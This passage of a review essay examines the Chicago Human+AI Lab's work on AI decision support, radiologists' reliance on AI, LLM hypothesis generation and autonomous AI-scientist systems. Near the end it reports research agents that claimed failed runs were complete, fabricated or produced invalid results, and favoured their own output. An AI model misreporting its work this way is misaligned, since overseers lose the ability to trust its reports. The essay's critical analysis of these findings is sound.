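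But a model fitted to people's intuition may also take on their errors. The commentary *Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation* argues that if human thinking is noisy and biased, an AI that complements it should compensate for these flaws instead of reproducing them. It criticizes another group's framework, Gonzalez and Heidari's "cognitive AI", which emulates human thought processes. The lab's models don't emulate these processes, and Liu and colleagues kept the true labels in the training objective. They still acknowledge that similarity judgments could carry bias, for example if the chest X-rays came from patients of one sex or racial group.

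Liu and colleagues tested part of the worry with a simulated person and drawings of two fictional insects. Head and body size determined the species, while tail length and texture were irrelevant. In the worst case, the simulated person judged similarity only by the irrelevant features. Neutral support from the fitted model then gave 75.9% accuracy, about the same as the ordinary model's 75.3%, so fitting the model to useless intuition made little difference. When the person's sense of similarity suited the task perfectly, the fitted model gave 100% and the ordinary one 92.9%. These results came after the researchers had removed judgments that matched an insect to the wrong species. Removing them improved decisions at every level of human skill simulated, which suggests that developers should correct human intuition against the truth before fitting a model to it.

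The danger of more convincing wrong advice looks more serious. With persuasive support, the simulated person who looked only at irrelevant features scored 100% with the fitted model and 70.4% with the ordinary one. That person knew nothing useful and got a perfect score only by following a model that was always right. If the model had been wrong, the same method would have led them to the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their ethics statement, but their experiments with real people used a model that was right about 97% of the time, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to its errors. The film review study is the best evidence against this concern, because fitted explanations reduced over-reliance there. But people understand film reviews well, and Lai and colleagues say it is unclear whether the benefit would carry over if the people supplying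 the judgments knew little about the task.

### Radiologists reading prostate scans

Crowdworkers without medical training may be a poor guide to how doctors use AI. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues asked eight practising radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy to look for clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI scans. Biopsies had established the right answer for every test case. The AI gave a yes-or-no prediction and outlined any suspected tumour. It was a standard medical-imaging network, so the study tests how experts rely on AI rather than the fitted methods described above.

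In Study 1, each radiologist diagnosed 75 cases alone, then saw the AI's prediction and gave a final answer. Study 2 took place at least 30 days later. The radiologists first saw how they and the AI had performed, then read 100 cases, 50 of them repeated, with the AI's prediction visible from the start.

| Who decided | Study 1 accuracy | Study 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 63.2% | Not measured |
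| Radiologists with AI | 66.2% | 69.6% |
| AI alone | 69.3% | 76.0% |
| Majority vote of radiologists with AI | 73.3% | 75.0% |

The AI helped a little, but on average the assisted radiologists remained less accurate than the AI. Scores were higher in Study 2 because the mix of cases was different. On the 50 repeated cases, assisted radiologists scored 65.7% the first time and 64.7% the second, so neither the feedback nor having already seen the AI's answers made them more accurate.

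Unlike the crowdworkers who judged hotel reviews, the radiologists mostly kept their own answers. In Study 1, the eight radiologists' first answers differed from the AI's in 181 readings. The AI was right in 109 of these, but the radiologists switched to its answer in only 29. The radiologists were right in the other 72 and gave up the correct answer in 8. They were better than chance at choosing when to switch, but they switched far too rarely. If they had chosen correctly in every disagreement, their accuracy would have reached 81%, well above the AI's, so there was plenty of room for complementary performance.

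This reluctance may fade as doctors get used to a system. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), Tan and co-authors followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an approved AI tool to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, on more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. This change is an improvement only if the AI is usually right in the cases where they used to overrule it.

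In Study 1 of the prostate study, a majority vote of the eight assisted radiologists did beat the AI, getting 55 of the 75 cases right against the AI's 52. Chen and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but their test drew samples of 400 from results on only 75 patients, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The vote did not beat the AI in Study 2. It also requires eight specialists to read each scan, at a median of more than two minutes each in Study 1, and few hospitals could spare that much specialist time for a gain of three cases.

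A much larger study found the same order of performance. According to Consultant360's *Multinational Study*, a research summary, 61 radiologists from 17 countries detected 96.8% of significant prostate cancers with AI help and 94.3% without it. They also correctly cleared slightly more healthy patients with AI help, but the AI alone outperformed them whether or not they had its help. AI's lead over unassisted doctors can now be far wider than the six points in the lab's Study 1. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that its system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases drawn from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials.

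## The move to language models and AI-assisted science

Saved copies of the Chicago Human+AI Lab's web pages show when its stated priorities changed. In June 2024, the lab's GitHub page gave two routes to the best AI for humans: collaboration "through explanations", and models that discover insights in data. The lab's page had the same wording in July 2025, but by April 2026 it no longer mentioned explanations and instead listed governance and democratic processes, healthcare, and scientific discoveries, in random order. In May 2026, the lab's own website listed only two current interests, AI for scientific discovery and the science of language models. Tan had ranked his own interests similarly in December 2025, with scientific discovery first, then understanding and improving language models, then democratic processes.

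The lab's research changed before its web pages did. It published its main method for generating hypotheses in April 2024, and discovering insights in data was already half of its older plan. Much of its work has moved from helping a person judge one case to helping scientists with whole projects, though the lab still studies people's decisions, as in the radiology studies.

Tan is also one of seven lead researchers in the Communication & Intelligence group, which spans the University of Chicago and the neighbouring Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. The group studies how AI models behave and how people and models can communicate and work together. Its members chose "communication" over "natural language processing" to include communication beyond language. The group fits the lab's newer interests better than its older ones because it treats models as something to investigate and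 talk to, not only as a source of predictions to explain.

### Hypotheses from examples

Scientific papers test hypotheses at length but usually say little about where they came from. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, tried to automate that earlier step. Their method, HypoGeniC, needs examples with known outcomes, such as pairs of tweets where one got more retweets. It works as follows:

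1. A language model reads a few examples and proposes general hypotheses, for instance that tweets with commands like "RT this" get more retweets. These go into a bank.
2. For each new example, the system takes the hypotheses with the highest scores and has the model predict the outcome using each one separately.
3. The system updates the scores of the hypotheses it has just tried.
4. If enough of them gave the wrong answer, the example goes into a pool of failures. When the pool reaches ten, the model proposes new hypotheses to account for them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring hypotheses, old or new.

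The score is

score = (correct predictions / *n*) + α√(log *t* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of examples on which the system has tried the hypothesis, *t* is the number of examples it has worked through so far, and α controls how much it favours hypotheses it has rarely tried. Zhou and colleagues borrowed the formula from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown odds. Suppose that after 100 examples one hypothesis has been right 56 times out of 80 and another 6 times out of 10. With α at 0.5, the first scores 0.70 + 0.12 = 0.82 and the second 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94. The system therefore tries the second one again, although its record is worse, because ten trials say little about how good it is.

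To predict a new case, the model can use the most accurate hypothesis in the bank. It can also take a vote among the predictions of the hypotheses that seem relevant, weighted by their past accuracy, or choose the hypothesis whose correctly predicted past cases most resemble the new one. The last method worked best on hotel reviews, where most hypotheses described the signs of either a genuine review or a fake one, but not both.

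Zhou and colleagues tested HypoGeniC on the Chicago hotel reviews that Tan's group had used since 2018, and on predicting which of two headlines or tweets was more popular. On the reviews, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 got 51.0% right after seeing three examples and 75.3% with the hypotheses. RoBERTa, a smaller model that the researchers trained directly on 200 reviews, got 84.0%. On headlines, the hypotheses raised Claude's accuracy only from 60.0% to 61.3%, or four more correct answers in a test of 300. The HypoGeniC results are somewhat inflated, because Zhou and colleagues reported its best result across many settings.

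The results were more encouraging on reviews of hotels in other cities, taken from other websites. RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 73.0%, while Claude with the hypotheses got 74.7%. A general rule seems to have carried over to the new data better than what RoBERTa had learned, although Llama 2, another model trained directly on the Chicago reviews, did better than both at 78.7%.

Some of the hypotheses repeated earlier findings, such as that fake reviews use more superlatives. The researchers found no earlier study proposing some of the others, including one that genuine reviews more often mention special occasions such as birthdays or weddings. The evidence for that hypothesis is that it helped a model predict whether reviews were labelled genuine or fake. Another hypothesis treated future travel plans as a sign of a genuine review, which contradicted an older finding that the word "future" is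 a sign of a fake one. Both could be right, because counting single words doesn't distinguish a guest who is planning another trip from one who vows never to stay there in future.

### Whether the hypotheses helped people

*Literature Meets Data* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) added published research to the method. A language model summarises up to ten papers on the question, then revises each batch of hypotheses, alternating between the papers and the examples that earlier hypotheses got wrong. A simpler version takes half its hypotheses from the papers and half from the data. The better of these combinations improved accuracy on unfamiliar data by an average of 3.4 points over hypotheses from data alone.

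Using the research literature did not always help. When GPT-4o-mini had to recognise AI-written stories, revising the hypotheses against the papers cut its accuracy on one dataset from 81.7% to 55.3%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the papers on detecting AI text contained few clues that could be put into words. Keeping the two sets of hypotheses separate until the end avoided this drop and gave an accuracy of 83.0%.

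The researchers also tested whether the hypotheses helped people, using 60 participants recruited online. Each participant judged 14 texts, and a randomly chosen group could consult three hypotheses. For AI-written stories, one hypothesis was that people write in a more conversational tone. No participant saw a model's answer for the text they were judging.

| Task | Without hypotheses | With hypotheses |
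|---|---|---|
| Is this hotel review fake? | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| Did an AI write this story? | 58.9% | 73.1% |

Both improvements were statistically significant, and participants reported using at least one hypothesis in more than 90% of their judgments of stories. This study continues the lab's older work on explanations fairly directly. In the 2020 tutorials, people studied written guidelines before judging reviews alone, and here a language model drafted the guidelines. The hypotheses also describe the pattern to the reader, which highlighted words mostly failed to do. In terms of the lab's theory of explanations, people learn something about the task itself from them.

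People had no AI answer to copy, so these gains can't have come from deferring to the AI's verdict, as the gains in the 2018 experiment could have. But people can still rely too much on a bad rule. Another hypothesis was that human writing contains more grammatical mistakes, which a newer model could easily imitate.

The experiment measured how much the hypotheses helped people, but it did not compare people with an AI working alone. Elsewhere in the paper, the two main language models scored between 71% and 78% on hotel reviews when they used hypotheses from the best combined methods. People with hypotheses scored 64.6%, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different samples. Liu and colleagues call the human test a proof of concept. They chose the three hypotheses partly by how much a model's accuracy fell without them and partly by their own judgment, so the result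 also depends on how well they chose.

### People as selectors and evaluators

Liu and colleagues wrote that they stopped at generating hypotheses because they considered it crucial to preserve human agency and oversight in research. Tan made a general case for this position in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* (October 2025), an essay in the Communication & Intelligence group's newsletter. The essay criticizes AI scientists, which are systems of language-model agents that propose ideas, run experiments and write papers with little human help.

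Tan thinks science is mainly a problem of allocating limited resources, while AI developers usually treat it as a problem of intelligence and expect smarter systems to produce more breakthroughs. There are far more possible experiments than money or laboratory time to run them, and far more possible papers than anyone can read. If AI wrote millions of papers and only a few contained breakthroughs, scientists might never find them. Making hypotheses easier to generate could even make things worse in fields where testing each one is slow and expensive.

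As AI takes over more of the production, Tan expects scientists to concentrate on two other roles. As selectors, they decide which ideas deserve resources, both at the start and as results come in. As evaluators, they check designs, code and findings to inform those decisions. He compares full automation to using a forklift to lift your weights at the gym. He thinks scientists should use the forklift to bring in more weights, but still do the lifting that builds their understanding.

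There are two reasons to keep people in these roles. The first is ability, since Tan expects human judgment to remain the bottleneck. The second is accountability, since what counts as an important problem depends on people's values and someone has to answer for the choice. Tan writes that AI could become effective at making some of these choices and still not be accountable for them.

The argument about values proves less than Tan wants. People can set priorities without making every selection themselves. A charity, for example, can tell a panel of experts which diseases matter to it and let them choose the grants. Much of evaluation also has little to do with values. Whether code has a bug is a matter of fact, and a machine that finds bugs reliably would be a good evaluator of code.

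Tan also gives little evidence that people select well. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of tests of research agents, describes two studies in which people's first impressions of ideas were a poor guide to how the projects turned out. In the first, judges rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than researchers' own. When experts then carried out the ideas, that advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the finished projects based on the researchers' ideas.

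### The lab's own AI scientists

Tan launched a website, hypogenic.ai, alongside the essay. Its main feature is IdeaHub, where scientists rate and discuss research ideas written by people or AI. A chat assistant helps them develop new ones. The site fits the essay well, although the ratings are the kind of early impression that the studies above give reason to doubt.

NeuriCo fits less well with the Chicago Human+AI Lab's focus on people and AI deciding together. Its name is short for Neural Co-Scientist, but the lab calls it an "autonomous research framework" in its documentation. A user supplies a title, a field and a hypothesis, or a link to an idea on IdeaHub. Agents running on Claude, Codex or Gemini then search the literature, find data, design and run experiments, and write up the results, as a formatted paper if the user wants one. A single command runs the whole process and publishes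 the project on GitHub, with an option to let the agents work without asking permission. If the agents can't find suitable data, they create synthetic data.

The lab also runs a weekly competition in which people vote on ideas and agents carry out the winning ones. *NeuriCo* (2026) reports on 180 runs over 20 weeks, covering more than 60 ideas in machine learning. The agents were good at reviewing literature, preparing data and honestly reporting when an experiment found nothing, but they "cannot judge research quality". This finding supports the essay and comes from people with some interest in their system doing well.

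An AI scientist can in principle be the producer that the essay calls for, with people choosing the idea beforehand and judging the paper afterwards. But running it with a single command leaves out the continuous selection that Tan considers essential, because nobody has to decide halfway through that the data are too weak or that a side result deserves more attention. The lab's GitHub account is also a small example of the overproduction he warns about. It grew from 30 projects in July 2025 to 110 in April 2026, and two of the recent ones have almost identical names and extend the same mathematical idea to networks.

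Agent4Science, a social network on which AI agents share papers, debate them and write peer reviews, is harder to reconcile with the essay. The UChicago Data Science Institute describes human oversight as central because people configure and direct the agents, but writing peer reviews is still evaluation, which the essay assigns to accountable scientists. The platform is reasonable enough as an experiment in how agents behave together, but some evidence is discouraging about its use to improve research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* also cites findings that teams of agents did worse than their best member and that research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do.

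### Research by AI in 2026

The essay's forecast has faced its most severe test in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). About 45% of the papers had computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

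Tan had expected AI to take over production, so the volume alone doesn't count against him. The machine-checked proofs do, at least in part, because they move much of evaluation to software too. A mathematician no longer has to read such a proof line by line to know that it is correct. People still have to decide which theorems matter, and the model in this case was given its problems. But checking correctness has traditionally taken much of the effort of evaluating mathematics, and the essay doesn't make an exception for mathematics.

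In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) do make that exception. Proof software can confirm a result or locate the error within seconds. In materials science, a simulation can take hours and give only an approximate answer, while making the material can take months and yield a result that still needs interpreting. In their example, an AI can propose solid electrolytes for batteries that conduct ions well, but a scientist has to judge whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture currently limits the field. They are also more cautious than Tan, concluding that autonomous AI scientists may be possible after fundamental changes in how developers train and test them.

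They cite a study of scientific agents in which the underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the system built around it for only 1.5%. If this also holds for research judgment, redesigning NeuriCo's pipeline would do little about its agents' main weakness, and the lab would have to wait for better models or put people back into the middle of the process.

Outside mathematics, the evidence from 2026 mostly supports Tan's view of what models can do now. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings.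 They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault in an evaluator.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found a similar leniency in two case studies. Agents had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They settled on a direction before the evidence justified it and relied on small synthetic datasets or hand-picked examples. Their own reviews mostly gave a "Weak Reject" to papers that human experts rejected outright. The agents responded with small revisions, whereas a harsher review might have led them to change course. With only two papers, the details of how the agents failed are more informative than the failure rate.

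These weaknesses leave people with a lot to check. In one large set of tests described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of tasks, and warns that a paper can read well even if nobody ran its experiments as described. It adds that human experts are more reliable reviewers than AI, but there aren't enough of them to keep up. This shortage is very similar to Tan's bottleneck and is a strong reason to keep trying to automate evaluation.

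Tan's forecast about ability could therefore fail field by field, starting where answers are easy to check. His claim about accountability doesn't depend on how good the models become, but accountability requires less of people than he suggests. Because of a sign error, OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts the day after posting them. The company was taking responsibility for a model's mistake, which it could do whether or not anyone there had selected those results or understood the proofs. A scientist can likewise sign a paper by NeuriCo and take the blame if it is wrong. That signature is much more useful to readers if the scientist has looked at the data and the code, because agents often report failed work as complete.
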